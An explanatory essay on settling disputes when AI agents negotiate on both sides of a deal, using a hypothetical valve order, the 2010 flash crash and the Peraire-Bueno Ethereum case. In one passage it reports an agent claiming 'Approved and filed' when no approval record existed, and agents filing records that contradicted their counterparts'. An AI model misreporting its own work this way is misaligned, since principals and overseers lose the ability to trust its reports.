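# Resolving disputes when both sides of a transaction are AI agents

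## What has to be decided when two agents disagree

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for someone else, such as by negotiating or paying, without that person approving each step. The person or company it acts for is its principal, and the other side of a transaction is the counterparty. According to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a report by the payments news site PYMNTS, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to close binding contracts with suppliers. Deals with an agent on both sides are newer. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026) dates the first ones on Keelvar, the purchasing platform Holland runs, to December 2025. Keelvar had 74 that month and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8 per cent of all its bidding rounds. These are the vendor's own figures. Growth is fastest in areas such as freight,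 parcels and packaging, where a formula can set the price.

When such a deal goes wrong, somebody has to decide whether the two principals have a contract, what its terms are and who bears the loss. No person took part in the negotiation. Often the only evidence is each agent's log, and the two logs may not match.

### How a deal between agents runs

A principal tells its agent what to buy, by when, and up to what price. The agent searches for suppliers, for instance in a directory of other agents, and asks one or more for a price. A supplier's agent replies with an offer. The buyer's agent can accept it, end the negotiation or make a counteroffer. This continues until one side accepts or gives up. Payment and delivery follow, in the order set by the terms. The process can be quick, with half of the bidding rounds on Keelvar in mid-2026 finishing within about two hours of launch. Holland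 warns that negotiation at machine speed leaves people less time to catch an error.

Each agent works from material the other cannot see. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 recorded runs of such agents. Each agent ran in a sealed container with private documents and instructions from its principal, and agents could communicate only by message. In the contract negotiations, each side filed its own record of the deal, and the messaging system did not compare the two records. Before filing, one buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the dates, monthly amount and discount it was about to enter and asked it to point out any differences. Other agents filed records that contradicted their counterparts'.

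### The valve dispute

In a hypothetical case, a company tells its agent to buy valves, and the agent negotiates with a valve manufacturer's agent. Afterward, the buyer's agent logs an order for 1,000 valves at $40 each, or $40,000, while the seller's agent logs an order for 10,000 valves at $38 each, or $380,000. The seller ships 10,000 valves, and the buyer refuses to pay.

Both logs look plausible. A lower unit price for a larger order is an ordinary volume discount, so the seller's figures make as much commercial sense as the buyer's.

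Whoever settles this dispute has to decide whether there is a contract and on what terms, which messages passed between the agents and why the logs differ, and who bears the loss. These three questions need separate answers. A judge may have every message and still be unable to say which terms the parties agreed on, or may find that no contract exists and still have to decide who pays for shipping 10,000 valves in both directions. *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, from the American Arbitration Association, lists four questions about identity, representation, terms and authority, most of which belong to the question about the contract.

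How much the buyer owes depends on whether there is a contract and whose version of it is right. The buyer owes $380,000 under the seller's version and $40,000 under the buyer's version, which also leaves the seller with 9,000 valves to collect and resell. If there is no contract, the buyer sends everything back and owes nothing for the goods, while the seller is left with the freight bill and whatever it spent on making or buying the stock.

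### Contract, authority and proof

A contract forms when one side accepts the other's offer. An offer is a proposal definite enough that a plain "yes" closes the deal. A reply that changes the price or quantity is usually a counteroffer, which replaces the original offer and needs its own acceptance. Courts generally judge these steps by what the words would mean to a reasonable recipient, and give little weight to private intentions. For the valves, the court needs the last offer and the reply to it. If the last offer was for 10,000 at $38 and the buyer's agent answered "accepted", the seller probably has its contract and the buyer's log is wrong.

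When agents make a deal, it can be harder to tell which act was the acceptance. The law firm FBT Gibbons lists several candidates: the user's first delegation, the standing settings, the permissions on the platform, the agent's own transaction, the merchant's display of its terms and the payment. The firm thinks most of the familiar tests still apply, and that courts will still ask whether one side reasonably presented the terms and whether the other assented to them.

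An acceptance binds a company only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. Actual authority is permission the principal has given, in words or by implication. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own conduct leads the counterparty to reasonably believe that such permission exists. Suppose the buyer had set a human purchasing clerk a limit of $50,000, and the clerk ordered $380,000 worth of valves. The clerk would have no actual authority to place the order, but it could still bind the buyer if the buyer had regularly let the clerk place orders of that size.

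Courts developed these rules for people, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to AI agents. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law. DeMott argues that an AI agent is its user's tool and not an agent in the legal sense, since legal agency is a relationship between two persons, but that apparent authority could still help make companies liable when they put such tools in front of third parties. Mik agrees that AI agents are tools but doubts that apparent authority would help. The doctrine depends on what a third party believes about an agent and its principal, and Mik thinks it is even harder to apply when software also represents the third party. It may also be unnecessary, because if the AI agent is a tool, its user is responsible for what it does. The buyer would then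 be responsible even if its software exceeded the $50,000 limit.

This argument depends on attribution, the legal rule that decides whose act a machine's action counts as. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that a United States statute accepts contracts made by "electronic agents" if their action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, and leaves the courts room to decide when it is. A principal can also adopt a deal after it is made, which lawyers call ratification. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor mentions this as one way companies could become bound by contracts their AI agents negotiated. A buyer that discovered the mismatch, said nothing and installed 6,000 of the valves would be in a weak position to deny the larger order.

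An approval matters only if it covers the terms the agent finally accepted. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. The agent obtains approval for an offer, the hotel revises the offer, and the agent accepts the revision. The airline's log then contains a genuine approval and a genuine acceptance, but nothing connects them. The same could happen with the valves if a manager approves 1,000 at $40 and the terms change to 10,000 at $38, but the file still contains the word "approved".

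The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is not good enough. In a civil case, the party making a claim normally has to show that its version is more likely true than not. A seller that sues for $380,000 has not met that burden if its only evidence is its own log and the buyer has an equally credible one. The rule is hard on people who can show that an error occurred but not how. In *Jones v. Western U. Tel. Co* (1883), a federal court in Arkansas upheld printed terms that limited a telegraph company's liability for errors in cheap-rate messages. A customer could recover more only by proving gross negligence or fraud, and a wrong word or figure in the telegram was not enough to prove either. The burden is different for card payments. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes, a merchant facing a chargeback (the reversal of a card payment after the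 cardholder disputes it) loses the money unless it can prove proper authorisation, and nobody has yet settled what would prove it when an AI agent made the payment.

Without such a rule, a dispute can stall. In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, an escrow agent was holding $428 until a buyer and a seller agreed that a parcel had arrived. The two sides' agents gave it different tracking numbers. The escrow agent's instructions did not let it pay the seller, and they did not let it refund the buyer on the facts the seller's agent stated, so it kept the money. The seller's agent had claimed that the delivery postcode matched the order. The seller's own record contained a different postcode, but the escrow agent accepted the claim.

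### How two logs come to differ

At least four explanations fit the valve dispute.

A message may have been altered or lost in transit. Suppose the seller's agent offers 10,000 valves at $38, and the buyer's agent accepts but then proposes cutting the order to 1,000 at $40. The second message never arrives. The seller's agent replies "confirmed" to the acceptance, and the buyer's agent logs that reply as consent to the change. Both agents handled the messages they received sensibly, but they disagree because the one-word confirmation did not identify the version it confirmed.

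An agent may also have recorded the deal incorrectly in its own log. For example, the two agents may have clearly agreed on 1,000 valves, but the seller's agent entered 10,000 in the order system. Language models do make this kind of mistake. In a staged security incident, Shekkizhar and colleagues observed an agent correctly identify the compromised computer in its written account but enter a different one in the form. In a contract negotiation, another agent reported "Approved and filed", but its team's lead agent found no approval record where it should have been.

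Someone may have edited a log after it was recorded. An employee who notices an expensive order has a motive to do so and may have the means. Srivastava (2026) points out in *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* that whoever controls an ordinary log can delete, change or insert entries without leaving a trace. Even an innocent company does not always have the original records. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) notes that one party may control the operational records, and that they may be altered or unavailable by the time anyone reviews them.

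Agents may also disagree because the exchange was ambiguous. Suppose the seller's agent quotes two prices in one message, $40 each for 1,000 and $38 each for 10,000, and the buyer's agent answers "Agreed, please proceed." One agent logs an order for 1,000 and the other logs an order for 10,000. Every message arrived intact and unaltered, so a perfect copy of the conversation would show what was said but not which order was agreed. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that two parties with identical records can still interpret an obligation differently unless they have agreed beforehand what their terms mean.

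The cause of the disagreement largely determines who should pay. A company that doctored its log deserves to lose, and a company whose agent garbled a clear agreement has a weak case for passing the cost on. If a message was lost, neither side is at fault, and the firm that carried it may have limited its liability, as the telegraph companies did. If the exchange was truly ambiguous, there may be no contract to enforce.

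### Provenance records and reasoning logs

Two kinds of record can help explain the disagreement. A provenance record shows what an agent was told and authorised to do, what it sent and received, and what it did, with the time of each. A reasoning log contains the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which may not reflect what caused the action.

For the valves, a good provenance record would contain the buyer's instruction, the spending limit, the exact text of every message in both directions and the entry in the order system, each with its time. A less detailed record may not help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, a description of the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. Both companies could keep such a log, and the two logs might show only a "completed" order at the same minute, with no quantity or price.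 *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) asks for more when two organisations are in dispute. The record has to tie each action to "who asked whom", through a chain of requests and approvals that a neutral outsider can check without trusting either company.

The buyer's agent's reasoning log might contain a line such as "1,000 at $40 is within budget, so accept." That line would be some evidence of how the agent processed an ambiguous quote, but not evidence that the seller's agent received an order for 1,000. The logged reasoning could also sound plausible without being what caused the agent to accept.

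Even a sound provenance record can be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's log passes every technical check for tampering and lists three outgoing emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log did not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper's finding for that email is "undecidable".

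### What changes when no human took part

Contracts with software on one or both sides already exist. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, compares three older arrangements. In ordinary online shopping, a person places the order. When an airline's pricing program deals with a human buyer, the airline may not know the exact fare, but one can say it intended the fare because it wrote a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. In algorithmic share trading, programs act on both sides, and neither trader knows the price at the moment of the deal. Agents built on language models add free-form negotiation, and they often give different answers to the same messages. An investigator who replays the valve negotiation may therefore get an order that matches neither of the two in the logs.

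If a human had been on one side, that person could have testified about the deal. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal case that Mik discusses, an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a fare. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and the customer could explain what he had read and what he did because of it. Nobody at the valve buyer or the valve seller witnessed the deal, so their employees can testify only about the instructions they gave and the logs they found afterwards. Questioning the agent adds little, because the model will compose a new answer from whatever records it has.

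Each side also keeps its own log, on its own system and by its own clock. Srivastava describes a purchasing agent that pays a supplier $500,000. Two days later the supplier calls the transaction unauthorised, and no third party can check either account without trusting one of the two companies. Even the order of events may be uncertain. If an acceptance and a revised offer crossed within the same second, the contract may depend on which came first, and timestamps from two separate clocks cannot show that.

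An error can also affect many deals. Holland writes that suppliers on Keelvar encode their pricing rules once, and their agents then apply them to every request. A fault in the rule for volume discounts would recur in every quote that used it. Consumer Finance Monitor expects class actions over errors repeated across thousands or even millions of transactions. Repetition could also give the valve buyer better evidence than anything in its own log, if the seller's agent had logged the larger quantity in hundreds of other orders where customers had asked for the smaller one.

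## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: rebuilding the record and cancelling the trades

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Computer programs made many of the trades, and in a few hundred securities they traded at prices nobody would have chosen, such as one cent for a share worth $40. That evening, the exchanges decided which of those trades would stand. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account, and people argued about the cause for years.

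The trading programs of 2010 were conventional software, not agents built on language models. But investigators had much the same difficulty as a judge in the valve dispute, because machines had traded with machines and the records were scattered among many companies.

### Twenty minutes of trading

The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint report on 30 September 2010. Their account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors who expect the whole market to fall often sell E-minis before selling any shares.

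Stocks were already falling before the crash, with investors worried about Greek debt and an uncertain British election. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 161 points, or about 1.5 per cent (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, gave this testimony to Congress five days after the crash.

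At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The joint report does not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that press reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, with no price limit and no minimum time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale of similar size using both human traders and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

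A target based on volume can go wrong when other programs trade heavily among themselves. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. The firms that buy those 900 do not want to keep them, so they trade them back and forth, which pushes volume up to 20,000. The program then sells 1,800, even though no new investor wants to hold them.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and try to hold very little, had built up about 3,300 E-mini contracts and began to sell them at 2:41. In the four minutes from 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, but traded nearly 140,000 in total. The E-mini fell 3 per cent in that time. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, called this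 "hot potato" trading in remarks quoted by Euromoney's *Securities trading*, an article that questions how much it explains.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, paused the contract for five seconds. The safeguard does this when the latest trade would set off a chain of automatic sales that pushed the price beyond a preset range. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price rose. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 as the price recovered and finished at about 2:51.

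Share prices followed shortly after. According to Schapiro's figures, the Dow fell 573 points in five minutes, from 10,445.84 at 2:42 to 9,872.57 at 2:47. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

Some individual shares did far worse than the index. Many firms' programs stopped trading once prices had moved beyond the firms' own safety limits, leaving few buyers. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks to give buyers time to appear, but other exchanges did not, and orders went there. Many of the sell orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. Some had begun as stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a share falls to a certain price. When the genuine bids ran out, those orders were filled against stub quotes, which are bids of a cent or so that dealers post only because they must quote some price, without expecting anyone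 to accept. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent within about three minutes, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.

Nearly all of these programs followed their instructions. *Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) treats this as the central difficulty in applying contract law to automated trades. The records of a one-cent trade in Accenture would show a standing bid, a matching sell order and an agreed price. Neither side could claim that its log showed something different, so the only dispute was whether the trade should stand.

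### A line at 60 per cent

Exchanges already had rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades, those priced so far from the market that they are obviously mistakes. When an event hit many stocks at once, the rules gave officials considerable discretion over the threshold. Schapiro testified that officials from the exchanges worked out a common standard as the markets closed on 6 May. They would cancel every trade between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 per cent or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. Schapiro first counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. The joint report later put the total at 326 securities and more than 20,000 trades. Nasdaq told its members that they could not appeal.

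Suppose a share last traded at $40 before 2:40. The lower line is then $16, which is 60 per cent below $40. One investor's stop-loss order sells 1,000 shares at $15.90 and another's sells 1,000 at $16.10. By 3:00 the share is back at $40.

The exchanges cancel the sale at $15.90. That investor gets back shares worth $40,000, and the buyer gets back $15,900 but loses a paper profit of $24,100. The sale at $16.10 stands, although the price was only 20 cents higher. The second investor has received $16,100 for shares now worth $40,000, so the investor loses $23,900 and the buyer gains the same amount.

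Cancelling a purchase could remove the buyer's profit and also leave the buyer with a loss. Suppose the buyer at $15.90 had resold the shares a minute later at $30. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the resale, since $30 is only 25 per cent below $40. The buyer would then owe 1,000 shares it did not have and would have to buy them at $40, losing $10,000 after bidding when almost nobody else would. Traders interviewed for the joint report said that uncertainty about which trades would stand affected their willingness to buy in a falling market, and many complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60 per cent figure by a process outsiders could not follow.

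Most people who sold at bad prices got nothing back. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) estimated that 14 per cent of securities fell at least 10 per cent below their 2:40 price. Anyone who sold at 30 or 50 per cent below that price had to accept the loss. The report also found that about 70 per cent of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share.

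The exchanges cancelled trades based on how far the price had fallen, regardless of who had been careless. An investor who had sent a market order without thinking got the shares back if the price fell far enough, while a more careful investor who sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price did not. Dhanoa proposes that courts first ask whether a party that used an automated contract had taken on the risk of the result, a test borrowed from American contract law. Many of the investors who got their shares back might well have lost under that test, because someone who sends a market order to sell agrees to accept whatever price is available.

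The exchanges could resolve the matter quickly because of conditions that many private deals lack. Every firm trading on an exchange had agreed in advance to rules that allowed cancellation. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, also cancelled trades after two programs agreed on a price 250 times the market rate, but the courts there held in *Quoine v B2C2* that its contract with users gave it no right to do so. The US exchanges could also compare each trade with a public price from 2:40. Buyers and sellers of US shares in 2010 exchanged money and shares three business days after a trade, so by the evening of 6 May nobody had yet paid for or delivered the shares traded that day.

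A price band would not catch the error in the valve dispute, because the unit prices are only 5 per cent apart and the mismatch is in the quantities. Two companies could agree on a similar rule for quantity, for instance that either may cancel an order within an hour if it is more than three times the buyer's usual size. This rule would work only while the valves were still in the warehouse.

### Fixed thresholds

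In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that replaced most of this discretion with numerical thresholds. The exchanges measure how far a trade's price was from a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before prices went wrong.

| Stocks affected | Reference price of the stock | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far away |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | $25 or less | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 | Over $25, up to $50 | 5% |
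| Fewer than 5 | Over $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 | Any | 10% |
| 20 or more | Any | 30% |

When a price move had already automatically halted trading in a single stock, the exchanges measured the 10, 5 and 3 per cent figures from the price that triggered the halt.

An event like the one on 6 May would fall in the last row. For the $40 share, the cut-off for cancellation rises from $16 to $28, and the exchanges would cancel both sales in the example. An investor who sold 1,000 shares at $28.10 would still have no remedy and would lose $11,900. The new rule therefore halves the largest loss a seller can be left with. It also cancels more trades, including some that buyers made in good faith and had already relied on. The wider threshold for large events limits these extra cancellations, since a halt or a general fall can move many prices by 10 per cent for good reasons.

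Regulators also tried to prevent such trades. Late in 2010 they banned stub quotes, and from 2013 the Limit Up-Limit Down rules stopped exchanges from carrying out trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares, the band is normally 5 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band stops a deal from forming, so no one has to decide whether to cancel it, and who bears the loss, after both sides think they have a deal. Agents' principals could similarly set a limit, which the agent cannot override, in the software that sends their acceptances.

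### Why the facts took five months

Investigators had to deal with an enormous number of records. Schapiro told Congress that traders had made more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. alone. On 6 May 2010, 10.3 billion shares in New York Stock Exchange companies changed hands, compared with just over 600 million on the main day of the 1987 crash, which officials had also had to reconstruct.

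The form of the records made the crash harder to reconstruct. The CFTC and SEC staffs wrote in their preliminary findings that trading took place in microseconds, but that firms and markets created and collected data in ways that were neither standardised nor fully automated. Each exchange recorded the orders it received, and each broker knew which customers its own orders came from. An order that a broker split among four exchanges could therefore appear in five sets of files under different labels. The Fiscal Times reported that the SEC had to ask the exchanges for the information it needed to explain the crash, which delayed the report by nearly five months.

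The E-mini was much easier to investigate because it trades only on CME, which held every order in sequence, timed by one clock. Gensler described the large seller to Congress on 11 May, five days after the crash. The preliminary findings a week later showed that the seller had traded from 2:32 to 2:51 and accounted for 9 per cent of the volume. Finding out what had happened across the stock exchanges took the rest of the summer.

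In the meantime, several theories circulated, including that somebody had typed billions instead of millions. Schapiro had found no such error by 11 May but could not rule it out, and the preliminary findings did not rule it out either. The heads of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq blamed each other on television.

The exchanges also disagreed about the facts, much as two agents' logs might conflict. Shortly before the worst of the fall, two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca. The rules allowed this if an exchange repeatedly failed to answer within one second. Arca said it had had no problem that justified the move. Each side could support its position with its own records, because a delay can come from the sending computer, the receiving computer or the line between them. Only measurements at both ends, made with synchronised clocks, can show which caused it.

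### One set of facts, several causes

CME responded to the joint report the day after it appeared, pointing out that the fund's contracts made up about 1.3 per cent of E-mini volume on 6 May and that the fund sold more than half of them while the price was rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* had reported a similar defence from Waddell & Reed in May. This is consistent with the joint report, which found that the program sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the low. But the 1.3 per cent figure covers the whole day. In the minutes before the low, the program's share was several times larger, and few investors were willing to hold the contracts it sold.

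Nanex, a company that sells market data, obtained the fund's list of trades. It concluded that the program had mostly placed offers and waited for buyers, and had held back when the price dropped sharply. Nanex thought the high-frequency traders did the damage when they resold what they had bought. Its case is stronger than CME's on one point, because it could compare each of the fund's trades with the market second by second.

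Andrei Kirilenko and three other economists had records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. Their study, *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the three days before, trading heavily while keeping their holdings small. A change in their behaviour is therefore unlikely to have started the crash. They may still have made it worse, since a habit that is harmless in a calm market may do harm when buyers are scarce. The economists also found that, for a short time, some investors wanted to sell far more contracts than others wanted to buy. Other traders bought the excess, but only at a much lower price.

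In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply and demand. According to the charges, his program kept $170 million to $200 million of E-mini sell orders on display for more than two hours on 6 May, at times over a fifth of all sell orders in the market, and changed them about 19,000 times. He switched it off at about 2:40, minutes before the price reached its lowest point. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time already served and a year of home detention.

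Neither offence required prosecutors to prove that the orders caused the crash, and economists who had studied the order book doubted that they did. Still, the case exposed a weakness in the first investigation. The orders had all passed through CME's systems, yet the joint report did not discuss them. The staff had complete records but had not searched them for that sort of conduct.

The exchanges could cancel trades on the first evening because their rule did not require them to identify the party at fault. If it had, they would have had to choose between a fund, a group of high-frequency traders and a man in London whom nobody had yet mentioned.

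### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The main response to the gaps in the data was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in US shares and share options. The SEC adopted Rule 613, which created the database, in 2012. According to SIFMA's *Government in the Dark*, the SEC ordered it because of the flash crash, and it has collected trading data since 2020. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, banks and asset managers, is a persistent critic of the system.

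Brokers and exchanges must report when a customer places an order, when a broker sends it on, and when someone changes, cancels or completes it. Reports are due the next morning. The system then links the reports so that an investigator can follow an order from the customer through several brokers to the exchanges that carried it out. If one firm reports sending an order to another and the second files no matching report, the system flags the mismatch, and the firms normally have until the third day after the trade to correct it. The companies in the valve dispute have no such system and might not discover their mismatch until the lorries arrive.

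The database does not cover futures. It would have sped up the work on the stock exchanges and on stub quotes, but an investigator would still have to get records from CME for the E-mini trades that begin the joint report's account. The database also relies on what firms report. If two firms' reports match, that is good evidence that an order passed between them, because a false match would require both reports to contain the same error. But neither report can show why a program sent the order.

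### When the clocks disagree

A shared database can put events in order only if the clocks that timestamp them are synchronized. Brokers in the audit trail must keep the clocks that time their automated orders within 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) of the official US time. Exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds). For orders that people enter by hand, the limit is one second.

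Suppose a seller's firm withdraws an offer and a buyer's firm accepts it 80 milliseconds later, with messages arriving instantly. Both firms' clocks are within the rules, but one is as far ahead as the rules allow and the other is as far behind.

| Event | True time | Clock error | Time in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller withdraws the offer | 14:45:28.000 | 50 ms fast | 14:45:28.050 |
| Buyer accepts | 14:45:28.080 | 50 ms slow | 14:45:28.030 |

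In the record, the acceptance comes 20 milliseconds before the withdrawal, but it actually came 80 milliseconds after. A court that relied on the record would wrongly find that the parties had formed a contract.

The two errors can add up to 100 milliseconds, so timestamps alone establish the order of two events only when the recorded times are further apart than that. At that afternoon's average rate of 17 million trades an hour, US stock markets carried out about 470 trades every 100 milliseconds. Between two exchanges the uncertainty is only 0.2 milliseconds, or about one trade at the same rate. European rules require high-frequency trading firms to keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds, so firms can meet a tighter standard if regulators are willing to make them pay for it.

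The order of messages can also be established without better clocks. Within a single exchange, the matching computer numbers orders as it handles them, so their sequence does not depend on any firm's clock. Two agents could get the same benefit by sending every message through one neutral service. A reply that identifies the exact message it answers must also be later than that message, whatever the timestamps show, and cryptographic logs use this fact. Neither method would fully resolve the example above if the withdrawal and the acceptance had crossed in transit. The parties would need to have agreed beforehand whether a withdrawal takes effect when one agent sends it or when the other receives it.

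### What the audit trail costs, and its future

When the SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, it estimated that the industry would spend about $2.4 billion to set up the system and $1.7 billion a year to report to it. Much of that money would go toward firms' own systems. The central database itself had a budget of nearly $250 million for 2024.

Who should pay for the consolidated audit trail (CAT) has been in dispute for years. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade group challenged the SEC's 2023 funding plan in court. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against the plan, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. The court put its decision on hold to give the SEC time for an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce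 Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that divides the audit trail cost for each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Later that month it also approved cuts to the system, including shorter data retention and less processing, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Some of these cuts can make later investigations harder, because charges may come long after the trading, as they did almost five years later in Sarao's case.

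The other main objection is privacy. The original design put the trades of every US investor in one place, together with the investor's name, address, year of birth and tax number. Critics feared theft of the data, and some argued that the government should not collect it on people it did not suspect of wrongdoing. PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026) summarises an amendment of January 2026 under which firms no longer report those personal details. An investigator who needs the name behind an order must now ask the broker, which brings back a little of the delay of 2010. Companies whose agents reported their deals to a common database would face a similar choice, since the records that could settle a dispute about valves would also reveal what each company pays its suppliers.

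In April 2026 the SEC asked for public comment on whether to overhaul the rules for its audit trails, citing cost, cybersecurity and civil liberties. SIFMA, in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, wants the SEC to run the system and pay for it from the budget it requests from Congress. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, as Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported. The proposal would put the database under the SEC's direct control, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would still have to report. Under a plan that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, set out in August and Markets Media published, they would send their data to the SEC or a body it chose, using the existing systems and formats.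 Atkins expected the change to take until late 2027.

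## United States v. Peraire-Bueno: a complete shared record and no agreed verdict

Ethereum, a network for trading digital currencies, records every completed trade in a single ledger that anyone can read. US regulators spent years trying to build a similar ledger for shares. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million on Ethereum in roughly 12 seconds by luring three traders' programs into bad purchases. Hardly anyone disputed which trades took place. Federal prosecutors called it fraud, and the brothers called it fair play in a contest between programs. In November 2025 a jury in New York could not agree on a verdict, and a year later the judge acquitted both men.

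### How the bots made money, and how they lost it

No company runs Ethereum. People who want to trade submit orders to a public queue, and the network adds them to the ledger in batches called blocks. The sequence of trades within a block matters because each purchase slightly raises the price for the next buyer.

Some traders run programs, or bots, that watch the queue and place orders before and after someone else's, a tactic called a sandwich attack. Suppose a coin trades at $1.00 and a large order to buy it appears in the queue. A bot first buys 100,000 coins at an average of $1.01. The large order then goes through at a higher price than it otherwise would have, and pushes the price up further. The bot sells its coins at $1.03 and makes $2,000, mostly at the other buyer's expense. Such trades are legal but have long been controversial, as Insurance Journal noted in its report on the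 trial.

The bot profits only if the customer's purchase comes between its two trades. If someone sells a lot of the coin at that point instead, the price collapses and the bot is left with coins it cannot sell for what it paid.

According to prosecutors, the brothers set a trap that used this weakness. The network randomly picks a participant, called a validator, to propose each block. About 90 per cent of validators used MEV-Boost, an optional program that lets specialists assemble the block. An intermediary called a relay keeps the block's contents hidden until the validator has committed to it. ForkLog reported that the brothers had acquired 16 validators. When one of these validators was picked, the brothers placed eight orders as bait for the bots. They then exploited a bug in a relay's software to see the block early, and replaced their own purchases with sales of the same coins.

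*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an example prosecutors showed the jury, in which one bot gave up $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. David Yakira, whose firm ran some of the bots, testified that he went to bed with $14 million and woke up with nothing.

### What the ledger left out

The ledger contains only what is in finished blocks. The brothers replaced the bait orders before the block was finished, and their message to the relay was not a trade, so evidence of both had to come from other computers.

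The two sides also described the trades differently. Prosecutors called the coins "particularly illiquid", meaning hard to sell. The brothers' lawyers replied, in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), that the coins traded widely on several exchanges. According to the indictment, the bots' orders also included a safeguard that blocked the first purchase unless the bait order came immediately after it. The defence pointed out that, if so, the purchases should never have gone through. The ledger could show that they did, but not whether the operators had written the safeguard badly or the brothers had found a way round it.

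The ledger also could not show what the brothers intended. Investigators found web searches about money laundering and how to get away with financial fraud, according to Fortune (2024). The searches suggest that the brothers expected trouble, but they do not show that the brothers told the bots or their operators anything false.

### Finding a false statement

Wire fraud is the use of electronic communications to obtain money by deception. US courts require a material false statement, broadly meaning one that could influence whoever receives it. The prosecutors had to find such a statement in events in which no one had spoken to anyone else.

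Prosecutors argued that the bait orders were deceptive. At a hearing in early 2026, covered in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutor Danielle Kudla said that the brothers had designed the orders to lure those specific bots, and that switching the orders from purchases to sales completed the deception. Patrick Looby, a lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno, answered that the orders included no promise about where they would appear in the block.

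The message to the relay was a more obvious candidate for a misrepresentation because it contained false data, but the relay was not the victim. By the time the relay received the message, the bots had already sent their orders and, on the defence's account, could no longer see or control them. The message therefore could not have persuaded the bots to send those orders.

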